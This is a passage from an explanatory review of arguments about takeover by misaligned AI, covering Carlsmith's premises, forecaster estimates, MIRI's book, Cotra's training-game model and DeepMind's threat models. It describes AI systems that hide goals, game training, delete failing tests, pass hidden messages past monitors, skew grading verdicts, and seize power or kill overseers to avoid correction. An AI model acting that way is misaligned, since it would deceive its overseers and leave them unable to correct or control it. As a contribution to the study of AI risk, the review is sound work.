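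Ben Garfinkel reaches a similar total mainly through premises 1 and 3. He thinks developers may find it easy to select for systems that don't seek power, and he doubts the instrumental convergence hypothesis as Carlsmith states it. He also points out that groups, rather than individuals, do most of the tasks in Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability. For example, thousands of people and many separate programs built the International Space Station. If a large network of AI systems takes over such work, any misalignment might come from how people connected the systems, and experience with large institutions could be a better guide than human evolution. Garfinkel is more optimistic about this kind of world. Carlsmith agrees, but suspects that much of the important thinking would still happen inside the individual systems.

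Garfinkel also found it hard to give a probability for disempowerment because he wasn't sure what it covered. He asked whether it included the scenario in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which computer emulations of human brains come to dominate the economy. Carlsmith replied that it depends on whether the emulations count as human and, if they don't, on how far people intended the change. If people lost power through a series of voluntary trades whose overall result most of them would have rejected, he considered that an edge case.

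The philosopher David Wallace's overall estimate is lower than Carlsmith's only because he gives APS systems a 10 percent chance of being feasible by 2070. If they are feasible by then, his other figures imply a 17 percent chance of disempowerment, while Carlsmith's imply an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Wallace's review is therefore pessimistic for anyone who now thinks feasibility by 2070 is nearly certain. His main hope is that building APS systems will require understanding AI goals well, which would make alignment easier.

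Thorstad's total is tiny mostly because of premises 3 and 5. Carlsmith gave each 40 percent, while Thorstad gave one 0.1 percent and the other 0.5 percent, which together divide the total by 32,000. He wanted a stronger positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that disempowerment would be permanent. But he was slightly more confident than Carlsmith that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

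Among the higher estimates, Eli Lifland's total is six times Carlsmith's. He agrees with Carlsmith about the first and last premises but assigns higher probabilities to the ones in between. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for APS systems was 2030, and he thinks there are many ways a useful warning shot could fail to occur.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) disagrees with Carlsmith about premise 3, partly because he expects people to deploy systems that don't even look safe. A developer might do so because a government had already stolen the code and was using it more recklessly. Soares also doubts that the world would get many trillion-dollar warning shots, because he thinks a system able to do that much damage could usually go on to cause an existential catastrophe. He called Covid-19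 a 10-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicted that it wouldn't even lead to a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

Carlsmith found the Covid example fairly compelling, but he could imagine warnings that people would heed. If an AI system crashed the financial system and released a biological weapon that killed 50 million people, and stopping it required shutting down the entire internet, he expected research bans and intense international cooperation to follow. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough, but thought a system was unlikely to be capable of that much harm but no more. Carlsmith was sympathetic, and said he had been considering changing premise 5 to reflect the link between a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment.

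One anonymous reviewer gives only a 10 percent probability to a trillion dollars of damage, because they expect warning shots to prevent it, but 90 percent to disempowerment if the damage does occur. Carlsmith's figures are 65 and 40 percent. Someone who expects correction to work can lower the probability of either premise, so the two estimates are more informative together.

### The superforecasters

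Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, how likely the same premises were. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* describes the project, which Open Philanthropy paid for. The forecasters first answered alone, then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another and revise their answers. The final figures are the medians of everyone's latest forecasts in May 2023.

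| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's running product | Superforecasters' running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment harder | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

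The superforecasters gave each of Carlsmith's first three premises a higher probability than he did, and the product of their three probabilities is twice his. They gave the last three premises much lower probabilities, but they and Carlsmith roughly agree on the chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Most of the disagreement is about what would happen after that damage. The superforecasters thought that people would almost certainly regain control, and they weren't convinced that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

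When asked directly for the probability that all six premises are true, the superforecasters gave 1 percent, five times the product of their answers for the individual premises. They could have set some of those individual probabilities too low, but medians can produce such a gap even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three forecasters give two premises probabilities of 20 and 90 percent, 20 and 20 percent, and 90 and 20 percent. The median for each premise is 20 percent, and multiplying the medians gives 4 percent. But multiplying each forecaster's own answers gives 18, 4 and 18 percent, and the median of those is 18 percent.

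The superforecasters also gave a 40 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. If it arrived by then, they gave a 6 percent chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these estimates imply a risk of at least 2.4 percent by 2200. This is consistent with the 1 percent figure, because the later date allows another 130 years for the catastrophe to happen.

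Carlsmith lowered his risk estimate only a little in response. The forecasters' written arguments hadn't changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-range questions, where they have less of a track record. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does. He was especially reluctant to defer on premise 6, which he considers largely a question of ethics.

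Carlsmith's first reason is weaker than it looks, as he partly acknowledges. Good forecasters may be better mainly at weighing considerations, and this skill might not show up in their written arguments. He also accepts that the superforecasters' lower numbers should make him at least somewhat less confident in his view if higher numbers would have made him more confident.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

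Soares thinks Carlsmith's estimate is much too low because it multiplies many probabilities. The hazards of long chains described earlier are called the multiple-stage fallacy. Forecasters may not fully assume that the earlier steps have happened, may avoid probabilities near 100 percent, and may miss ways for the conclusion to be true even if a premise is false.

Someone trying to look reasonably uncertain might give every step about 50 percent. With n steps, the total is then about

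1/2ⁿ,

which is 12.5 percent for three steps and 1.6 percent for six. Soares notes that Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between these figures, and worries that it reflects the format more than the evidence. He found a milder version of the problem in his own guesses. His three-step version gives 77 percent (85, 95 and 95 percent), but his six-step version gives only 69 percent.

Correcting the estimates takes more than raising every number. Soares argues that the later steps of a surprising prediction become more likely if the first few come true, because whoever made the prediction probably understood something important. He thinks the forecaster Nate Silver missed this when he estimated Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination stage by stage. If Trump got through the early stages because he was an effective campaigner, the same ability would help him in the later ones.

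Carlsmith agrees that a hidden common cause can link the premises, and says a good argument should make that cause a separate premise. For AI, he suggests possible causes such as a fast takeoff and a generally incompetent civilization. But he sees no obvious reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when APS systems arrive.

Carlsmith also defends breaking arguments into steps, because some predictions require many separate things to happen. It would be a mistake to treat winning the lottery, being struck by lightning and being eaten by a shark on the same day as a single event with a substantial probability. A short argument can leave such conditions unstated. For example, "AI will kill everyone" requires that someone build the AI and that people fail to stop it. He thinks even his three-premise version has close to the minimum number of premises.

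Carlsmith doesn't think that catastrophes in which one of the premises is false make up more than half the risk from power-seeking AI. On his view, including them would at most double his total to about 10 percent, still far below Soares's estimate.

In his review, Kokotajlo gives the six premises probabilities that multiply to about 44 percent, but he puts the total risk at 65 percent. The six premises alone would produce that total if he kept his 77 percent for the first and raised the other five to an average of about 97 percent each. If his six figures stand, around a third of the risk he sees comes from scenarios in which at least one premise is false.

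### Arguing for survival instead

In an appendix, Carlsmith reverses the argument so that readers estimate the probability that humanity avoids this catastrophe. He meant this to help people who feel that the sceptical answer is always a low number. Soares objects that the main problem remains, because any one false premise is still enough for survival. Someone who gives each of six premises a 50 percent probability would put the chance of survival at 63 in 64.

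Soares suggests instead listing the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. These might be at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Purely as an illustration, he gives these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which multiply to a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Multiplying cautious probabilities in this way makes survival look unlikely, just as it earlier made catastrophe look unlikely.

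Carlsmith found this helpful but doubts that humanity needs all three conditions. People could survive with less time, or a mediocre research community could succeed if the problem is easy. If survival is certain when all three conditions hold and has a 20 percent chance otherwise, the overall chance of survival rises from 22.5 to 38 percent. The argument for doom therefore depends heavily on how necessary the conditions are, just as Carlsmith's argument depends on how much risk his six premises leave out.

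Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, finds a related effect in a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, which treats humanity's protections as a series of layers. He argues that someone with no idea how well the layers work should give doom a higher probability than they might first suppose, because of the way the layers are related. A person can therefore start from the same ignorance and get very different answers from two models with different structures.

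Lifland also objects to asking only how catastrophe would happen. He thinks people should ask how the world could reach a position in which nobody is likely to build a system that takes over, just as players of strategy board games often look for "win conditions", positions from which they are confident of winning. One such position might involve an agreement among the major developers to slow down, with safe AI systems used to detect dangerous ones.

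There may be many developers, and people who picture one AI system trying to take over may think it quite likely to fail and forget that others will follow. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 20 developers independently has a 5 percent chance of releasing a system that disempowers humanity. The chance that at least one does is 64 percent. Lifland thinks the cumulative risk justifies probabilities that would seem overconfident for any single system.

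Carlsmith accepts that his report could say more about the need to reach a point where nobody deploys such systems. But he thinks a full account of winning would be too broad for the report, because it would have to cover the misuse of aligned AI, disappointing futures without any obvious disaster, and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland replies that one can leave those topics out and still ask which situations would be stable enough to prevent a takeover. That seems right, and it would make the fifth premise easier to judge, because containing one system does little to prevent a takeover if the next one is just as dangerous.

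### Averaging the twelve reviews

These estimates differ so much that their average depends on the kind of average used. The twelve totals have a median of 2.75 percent and a mean of about 17 percent, if we count "over 77 percent" as 77 and the other anonymous reviewer's "below 0.001 percent" as 0.001. Kokotajlo's and Soares's totals make up 70 percent of the sum. Without them, the mean falls to about 6 percent and the median to 2 percent.

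If you think each reviewer is equally likely to have the right probability, your own probability of catastrophe should be the mean of their estimates. An estimate of 77 percent should raise your probability considerably, even if it has only one chance in twelve of being right. The median describes a typical reviewer and doesn't reflect how extreme the others are.

A third option is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds for a probability p are p/(1 − p). Multiplying the twelve odds, taking the twelfth root and converting back to a probability gives about 1.3 percent. This average is very sensitive to tiny estimates. If Thorstad raised his total from 0.00002 percent to 0.2 percent, the geometric average would double to about 2.7 percent, while the ordinary mean would rise by less than 0.02 percentage points.

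None of these calculations can add to the evidence the reviewers had. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that risk analysts should also use other tools for handling uncertainty, because expert probabilities rest on so little empirical evidence.

### A simulation that seems to dissolve the risk

Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that it is a mistake to summarise each premise with a single number. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, adapting Carlsmith's premises to ask about catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at any date, assuming that people invent AGI. Multiplying the pooled answers for each premise gives an 18.7 percent probability of catastrophe, and pooling the respondents' direct estimates gives 23.2 percent.

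Bates borrowed his method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had applied it to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when calculations suggest there should be many. A computer randomly picks one respondent's answer for each premise, so the answers usually come from different people. It multiplies these answers to get one possible level of risk, then repeats the process 5,000 times.

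About half of the simulated risks are below 3 percent, and about one in twenty is 50 percent or higher. The geometric mean is 1.6 percent, which Bates gives as his headline figure. The results cluster at the low end because a high probability at one step can't make up for a very low one at another. For example, four steps at 60 percent, one at 10 percent and one at 100 percent give a total risk of about 1.3 percent. Bates found a similar pattern when he used only the estimates of the 14 self-described experts, although fewer of the simulated risks were below 3 percent.

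He concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world and that researchers should put more effort into finding out whether we do. He still considers a 1.6 percent risk of humanity's disempowerment too high.

The main objection in the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* is that bets should be based on the mean of the simulated probabilities, not on 1.6 percent. The paper's method suits the Fermi paradox because the original calculations estimated a number of civilizations. If a coin toss determined whether there were 10 billion civilizations or none, the average would be 5 billion, but there would still be a 50 percent chance of none. In the AI case, each simulation already produces a probability. If a coin toss determines whether the risk is 3 or 33 percent, the probability of catastrophe is the mean, 18 percent.

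By this reasoning, Bates's results rule out his headline figure. In the version under discussion, 7.6 percent of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35 percent, so those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk. The ordinary mean of the simulated risks was 9.65 percent.

Random sampling doesn't reduce this mean at all. When X and Y are independent,

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y],

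so the average of many products is the same as the product of the averages, apart from random noise. The fall to 1.6 percent comes from using a geometric mean to summarise the simulations. The gap between 9.65 and 18.7 percent has a similar source, since the larger figure comes from pooling the answers to each question with a geometric mean of odds.

Bates replied that he cared more about the full spread of results than about any average. He gave the example of buying a house in an area where some houses have dangerous wiring. The chance of a fire is 50 percent a year if a bad electrician did the work and 1 percent otherwise. A buyer who knows only that the average risk is 10 percent might take out expensive insurance, when it would be better to find out who did the wiring. This is a good argument for investigating the most uncertain premises, but it doesn't lower the average risk.

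The comparison also assumes that different survey answers correspond to different kinds of world. They may instead be different opinions about the same world, or about things people can still change. If three-quarters of respondents think alignment is hopeless, they might mean that the technical problem is impossible, or that careless companies will build advanced AI first. Regulation could help with the second problem, but the survey doesn't separate the two.

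Another critic argued that the survey makes the multiple-stage fallacy worse. A careful individual may remember to condition each estimate on the earlier steps, but in a large group some people will forget, or stay near 50 percent because anything else feels overconfident. The simulation then spreads their low answers across many of the results. The critic expected a model with several independent routes to disaster to give a much higher probability and to be biased in the opposite direction. Bates agreed that his results depend on the structure of Carlsmith's model and that he had not properly explored other structures.

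He also acknowledges that the method is very sensitive to links between the premises. Mixing answers from different people removes these links. Suppose one of ten respondents gives a very low probability for all six premises, and the other nine give high ones. Only 10 percent of the original forecasts are very low. But a simulation that draws each answer separately will include at least one of the optimist's answers 47 percent of the time, so one person will make nearly half of the simulated worlds look safe.

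## Other models of takeover by misaligned AI

In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe happens only if all six premises are true, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, consider it the default outcome. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that humanity would not survive the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses humans in every ability, including scientific and military ones. They think this is true whether the builder is a careful democracy or a dictatorship.

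In *The Problem*, a shorter version of the argument that MIRI published in 2025, MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of human extinction above 90 percent if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. The figure isn't tied to a date and covers only extinction. It is also conditional on governments not responding that way, whereas Carlsmith's estimate allows for whatever people might do by 2070.

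### Goals that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect a superintelligence to pursue goals persistently, meaning only that it keeps steering toward some result when things get in its way, whether or not it has anything like desires. The chess program Stockfish does this when an opponent blocks its plan and it finds another way to try to win. MIRI thinks any system that can finish long, difficult projects in a surprising world will need the same persistence, so developers will create it because it is useful. People who try to retrain the system or switch it off then become obstacles to its goals, which is the instrumental convergence that Carlsmith also relies on.

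Developers can't currently choose what goals an AI ends up with. MIRI distinguishes between picking the right goal for an AI, called outer alignment, and getting a chosen goal into the system at all, called inner alignment. It considers inner alignment the more basic problem. Engineers don't write goals into a neural network but set up a process that adjusts the network until its outputs score well, and they can't yet tell what goals the finished network has.

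*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, uses squirrels to illustrate the problem. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter and breed. In principle, evolution could have produced a squirrel that stored food as part of a plan to pass on its genes, but such a squirrel would need to understand winter, hunger and mating. An urge to hide nuts was much easier for evolution to produce. Similarly, a liking for sugar once led people to nutritious food, but then people invented junk food.

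Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent, the method of small adjustments that trains neural networks, to give models drives in the same way, by favoring whatever improves the score soonest. They think flattery is already an example. Training often rewarded language models for flattering the user, and the models seem to have developed something like an urge to flatter, even when the user is at risk of psychosis.

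They also give a reason that doesn't depend on crude urges. "Do what helps the user" and "do what makes the user say it helped" fit the training data equally well, so a sophisticated planner could learn either goal.

### The sharp left turn

Developers can find and correct bad goals in a weak system, but Soares predicts that this will stop working in a "sharp left turn". According to *Threat Model Literature Review*, he expects AI research to produce, at some point, a system whose abilities carry over to almost everything, including physics, bioengineering and psychology, well enough that it could threaten the whole world more or less alone. He expects the methods that kept earlier systems in line to fail at the same time, and for essentially the same reason.

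Soares's explanation is that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Being good at getting things done has a logical structure that is much the same for any goal, so a system tends to move toward that structure as it improves, but nothing in the structure moves it toward human goals. Training may have made a weak system behave well without setting its goals correctly, and a more capable system can find ways around whatever the training did.

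*A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's online material, which divides the alignment problem into Before and After. Researchers have to align an AI before it is able to kill them, and the alignment has to last under the different conditions after it becomes able to. MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

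The DeepMind reviewers thought Soares gave little direct argument for the claim. He relies heavily on an analogy with humans, who came to understand what evolution had selected them for but didn't adopt it as their goal. But developers can try to produce lasting goals, which evolution didn't do. The structure Soares describes might also support accurate thinking before it supports the pursuit of goals, in which case people would get a superhuman tool before a superhuman agent. The reviewers saw little sign of sharp turns in machine learning, where abilities had emerged gradually, but noted that Soares's model doesn't predict sharp turns in weak systems.

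### Why people would lose, and why they would die

MIRI asks readers to imagine a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think 10,000 times faster than people do. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. Physical experiments would speed up much less, so MIRI expects a superintelligence to plan as carefully as the designers of space probes, who can run few tests, and to favour very small machines or engineered microbes because these work quickly. MIRI also expects it to hide its abilities until it could win. It could prepare several attacks, only one of which would have to succeed.

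Misaligned AI could cause human extinction without being hostile to people. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". People need air, water, sunlight and food, all of which a superintelligence could put to other uses. MIRI also thinks that heat and waste from rapidly growing machine industry could make the Earth uninhabitable within months. A superintelligence might also kill people deliberately to stop them from building a rival.

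Some economists' reasoning suggests a more hopeful outcome, because under the law of comparative advantage, even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that this fails when the stronger party gains more by taking over than by trading, just as people stopped keeping horses for their labor once they had cars.

This reply explains why a superintelligence might not need people, but extinction also depends on Soares's condition that it doesn't care about them *at all*. A system with even a slight preference for human survival might leave people alive but disempowered if keeping them alive took few resources.

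### What the reviewers dispute

A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* largely concedes that a misaligned AI would succeed, agreeing that a superintelligence with long-term goals and no particular preference for human welfare would end humanity. Most of the dispute is about alignment and the years before superintelligence.

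Quintin Pope had already criticised the evolutionary analogy in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution had no way to make them care about it directly. AI systems encounter human values throughout their training, and learn about them before developers begin to shape the systems' goals. This weakens the case for expecting strange goals, but a system can understand the difference between helping people and winning their approval and still learn to seek approval instead. However, a desire for approval is much less alien than the goals Yudkowsky and Soares predict, and developers know to test for it.

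In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier complains that Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) doesn't fully explain its premises. One dispute that followed was whether the book's argument needs an intelligence explosion. *Contra Collier on IABIED* argues that it doesn't, and cites the scenario in the middle of the book. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote that scenario about AI systems that have little ability to improve themselves and that become vastly superintelligent only after humanity has lost control.

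Slow progress could still make a takeover less likely. *The Problem* states that AI vastly outstrips humans at a task as soon as, or very soon after, it can do the task at all. On the forum LessWrong, a critic objected that this wasn't true of chess, essay writing or programming, and a defender of the essay agreed that the wording was exaggerated. If AI systems of roughly human ability are around for several years before much more capable ones arrive, people can study them and use them for safety research. One critic thought that three such years would make a takeover about a third as likely.

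Another defender answered with a story about a city that raises a dragon. The citizens can practise only on a dragon too small to burn the city down, and what they learn must work the first time on one large enough to do so. This is true however slowly the dragon grows, and even if the city raises a hundred of them.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who took the other side, agreed that no plan removes all the risk but denied that the story shows the citizens will probably fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, despite the differences between them. Anyone who argues that safety methods will fail once an AI can take over must therefore explain why that ability would make them fail. Shlegeris accepted that an AI might behave well only because it is waiting for its chance, but he saw no reason why scheming against developers should require as much ability as taking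 over the world. Developers can therefore expect to encounter schemers that are too weak to win, and there is no obvious reason why methods that work on these would fail just when a takeover becomes possible.

The defender answered with an example in which two dozen things change between the safe period and the dangerous one. Careful researchers see early signs of twelve and foresee another six, which leaves six surprises. The overall risk depends on how likely each surprise is to cause disaster, which we can't estimate from the story of the dragon. If each independently has a 10 percent chance, the overall risk is 47 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, it is 98 percent.

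*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* stressed that MIRI regards current alignment work as insufficient, not irrelevant. In response, the philosopher William MacAskill asked how anyone can be sure the work will still be insufficient after researchers have had help from near-human AI systems and gained extra time. He puts the existential risk from AI takeover between 1 and 40 percent, and had earlier given 1 to 10 percent for existential risk from AI. He wants people to try everything that might help, including ways to slow AI development.

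A commenter reversed the question and asked how anyone could be sure enough of success to do without a worldwide ban. MacAskill doesn't claim to be sure, and his own range allows for a large chance of failure. Someone could reject MIRI's 90 percent estimate and still support a ban, since a 20 percent risk of losing everything might justify one.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should be filled with evidence. The book's distinction between Before, when AI is too weak to take over, and After, when it is strong enough, makes such evidence hard to find. If we discount good behaviour by weak systems as evidence about superintelligence, we must largely discount their bad behaviour too.

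The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks that even a superintelligence under full human control would be destabilising at best and fatal at worst, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Mowshowitz remarks that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, seem to regard this as a problem they would love to have.

### Cotra's model

Ajeya Cotra's model is easier to test because its assumptions about companies and training are explicit. In her 2022 report, she argues that the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to takeover unless developers take specific countermeasures. According to the *Threat Model Literature Review*, her argument assumes that companies train powerful models as fast as they can, that their method of general pretraining followed by human feedback on many kinds of task is enough to produce systems that can advance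 science, and that they take only the most basic precautions against a takeover.

Cotra then follows a model, Alex, that a company trains in a laboratory. Human evaluators reward Alex for being competent and for appearing safe. Alex becomes a creative planner that can pursue long-term goals. It also develops situational awareness, meaning it knows that it is a machine-learning model, how it was trained, and what its evaluators are like.

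This knowledge helps Alex earn reward because evaluators make mistakes. A model that can predict those mistakes will sometimes score higher with work that only looks good than with work that is good. Cotra calls this playing the training game. While people are in control, playing the game well looks almost the same as being obedient. The company then deploys many copies of Alex to automate research and development, and people begin to lose control. At some point, Alex can achieve more of its goals by taking power than by pleasing people.

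If Alex wants reward, taking over would let it control its own reward. If training gave it some other goal, power would let it pursue that goal without interference. Either way, it has a reason to defend itself against people who try to regain control, possibly by killing them.

Cotra doubts that better human feedback, more varied training or requiring Alex to explain itself would help much. These measures change the training but not Alex's motive to do whatever earns high reward. She has more hope for methods that researchers had explored less, such as judging how a system reaches a result instead of the result alone, or inspecting the network for signs of its motives. The DeepMind reviewers found the boundary between the two groups of methods unclear. For example, developers might stage opportunities to seize control and train Alex not to take them, but Alex could learn to pass those tests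 as well.

They thought Cotra made a strong case under assumptions that were pessimistic but not implausible. They also suspected that she didn't need the assumption about human feedback, since any training that produces a competent, creative planner could lead to the same danger. Her conclusion depends more on the assumption about precautions, and would no longer follow if companies adopted the better countermeasures. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, don't think that any method now available would save us.

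### Christiano's second story

Alex is one model with many copies, but the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a takeover by many different systems, with no mastermind. This is the second of two stories in his essay "What Failure Looks Like". The next section covers the first, in which people lose their influence gradually.

Christiano treats training as a search through an enormous number of possible behaviors. Some of these involve seeking influence, including control over weapons and people. A system without influence can best gain it by doing what its overseers want, so influence-seeking systems will score well on most training objectives. The search can therefore select them without anyone intending it.

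These systems spread through the economy. Eventually some become powerful enough that pleasing their overseers is no longer the best way to gain influence, and there are visible disasters, such as an AI-run company stealing the money it manages. People understand what is happening, but they depend on AI too heavily to remove it. Then, during a war, a natural disaster or some other period when society is vulnerable, one system does something drastic. This changes the situation for all the others, and they fail one after another, along with the human institutions around them.

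The danger comes from correlated failures. Suppose ten systems each have a 10 percent chance of turning against people in a crisis. If the chances are independent, all ten will do so in one crisis out of ten billion. If all ten respond to the same sign that human control is weakening, it could be one crisis in ten. Carlsmith hoped that misaligned systems might get in each other's way, but in Christiano's story they don't need to cooperate or even share a goal, as long as the best moment to act is the same for each of them.

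The DeepMind reviewers found the story plausible, partly because training might produce influence-seeking more easily than the narrow range of behaviour that developers intend. But Christiano doesn't say which systems people have automated or how each one goes wrong, so it is hard to judge how likely the cascade is. Governments might also require humans to make military decisions, which would leave people a means of physical defence. Influence-seeking would score well in training if it arose, but Christiano doesn't explain why it would arise.

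### DeepMind's comparison of threat models

DeepMind's safety team sorted these and other models by the technical cause of the misalignment and by how it leads to catastrophe. The grid below combines *Clarifying AI X-risk* with the headings of the literature review.

| Path | Specification gaming | Both causes | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system seeks power | Cohen | Carlsmith, Christiano's second story, Cotra, Ngo, Shah | Soares, Hubinger |
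| Many systems interact | Critch, Christiano's first story | none | none |

The team expects many AI systems to exist in every realistic scenario, so a model belongs in the bottom row only if the harm comes from complicated interactions among systems that society relies on and can't easily stop. Christiano's second story is therefore in the top row, where the systems seek power.

The next section covers the two models in the bottom row. The top row includes four that this section hasn't yet described:

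- Cohen and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for keeping a room at the right temperature. It discovers that its reward really depends on the sensor's reading and tampers with the sensor, and they argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would do this sort of thing with catastrophic results.
- Ngo argues that training on longer and longer tasks rewards general strategies such as sounding persuasive and acquiring resources, and that a system aware of its situation can hide these from its overseers.
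- Shah treats any successful training method as a huge search through possible programs. He expects it to find one that roughly chooses plans by their consequences, which is dangerous if the program's measure of success is wrong and always improves with more resources.
- Hubinger compares a model that shares its developers' goal, one that defers to it and one that only pretends to. He thinks training is most likely to produce the pretender, because almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to pretend.

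The two empty cells are for catastrophes that involve many interacting systems and are caused at least partly by goal misgeneralization. The team had not studied interacting systems much and suggested that others fill the gap. In one hypothetical case, thousands of firms manage their supplies with AI systems that all learned their goals in prosperous years, and when a famine comes, the systems all competently pursue the wrong goal.

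According to a 2023 cheat sheet of AI risk models, the grid's technical causes were too coarse. Its compiler thought, for instance, that Cohen's model was closer to goal misgeneralization than to specification gaming. The cheat sheet also recorded the social causes of each catastrophe, most often competitive pressure. The grid omits social causes, which is a real gap. If Cotra's companies followed the same training method more slowly and carefully, the outcome might be different, but her model would stay in the same cell.

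The team also acknowledged a problem with its definitions. A failure counts as specification gaming if the feedback was wrong for even one of a huge number of training examples, although that example probably made no difference.

### The team's consensus, and a later doubt

The DeepMind researchers also asked which threat model would most likely explain an existential catastrophe if misaligned AI caused one. They did not estimate how likely such a catastrophe is. Their answer starts from the scaled-up networks and mixed technical causes described earlier.

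In the rest of their account, training produces a system that compares plans by their outcomes, using a measure nobody intended. This might happen mainly in the later stage of training, because its tasks benefit more from planning than text prediction does. The system seeks power and hides this. Researchers struggle to see what is happening inside it, and important decision-makers don't understand the warning shots well enough to respond. The team considered Cotra's model the closest to its own.

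The agreement among the many models in one cell of the grid is weaker than it looks, because the researchers placed a model under "both causes" even if it would still work without one of the causes. They also said that alignment researchers continued to disagree about how hard the problem is and what would count as a solution, the questions that separate Shah from Soares.

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, a separate document on Yudkowsky's arguments, lists some open questions, including whether AI systems will become useful for alignment research before they become capable of advanced deception. Shlegeris and MacAskill's hopes depend on AI systems becoming useful first.

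A co-author of *Clarifying AI X-risk* later reaffirmed both the grid and the consensus model, but was uncertain how the model's deception compares with other ways that AI could prove dangerous. Such deception requires a system to be strongly directed at a goal, and the co-author didn't know whether language models would become so. They would also add a newer argument by Soares, that honesty is hard to separate from general ability. If people can't reliably tell deceptive reasoning from honest reasoning, their feedback will sometimes reward deception however careful they are.

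### Recent evidence on training and deception

These models share the assumption that imperfect feedback produces behaviour nobody wanted, and it has held up well. Language models flatter people. In the 2025 LessWrong debate, the defender of the dragon argument pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was deleting the tests its code had failed instead of fixing the code. The 2026 experiments with text-based worlds, described earlier, showed the same gap between a visible score and what people wanted.

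But this kind of behaviour doesn't look much like Alex's. A system that was playing the training game skilfully wouldn't delete tests where its developers could notice. The systems that do this seem to be pursuing whatever reward is immediately available, as Shah would expect when the longest training tasks last about a week. This behaviour fits Yudkowsky and Soares's account more easily than Cotra's, because they expect AI systems to pass through a stage of shallow drives on the way to superintelligence, though the evidence doesn't show what comes after that stage.

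Companies kept releasing more capable models while these problems persisted. This is evidence for Cotra's assumption that they would race, and against the hope that small failures will make developers stop.

Evidence that AI systems can deceive is stronger than evidence that ordinary training makes them deceptive. MIRI cites an Anthropic study from January 2024 in which researchers gave a model secret instructions, and the model kept them hidden during testing and reasoned, not very competently, about when to lie. The study therefore supports the claim that tests can miss a hidden aim, but it does not show how often such aims would arise by accident. According to The Argument, oversight is also harder because one AI system can pass information, such as its favourite animal, to another in a list of numbers that looks innocent to a human reader.

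Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objected that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. When the review was republished, its author conceded that a 2026 report from Anthropic might count against this objection. Anthropic had models grade transcripts. When told that a negative judgment would lead to "punishment" for whoever wrote the transcript, the models gave positive judgments about 74 percent of the time. That figure fell to 3 percent when they were told that a positive judgment would lead to punishment, although they had no memory of the earlier exercise.

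The models skewed their judgments as if they preferred to spare the author punishment. Reluctance to see someone punished is a familiar human motive, and nothing in the result suggests a long-term plan. But the result is awkward for people who hope to use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, because a supervisor with its own reasons for leniency will report that all is well when it isn't.

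## Gradual loss of human control without a takeover

People could lose control of the future without any AI system setting out to take it. Companies, governments and individuals might hand decisions to AI one at a time, usually because it does the job better or more cheaply. Each handover could be sensible for whoever makes it, yet together they could leave humanity unable to change course. Paul Christiano traces this risk to goals that are easy to measure, Andrew Critch to competition between firms, and Jan Kulveit and colleagues to the end of society's need for human work.

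### Getting what you measure

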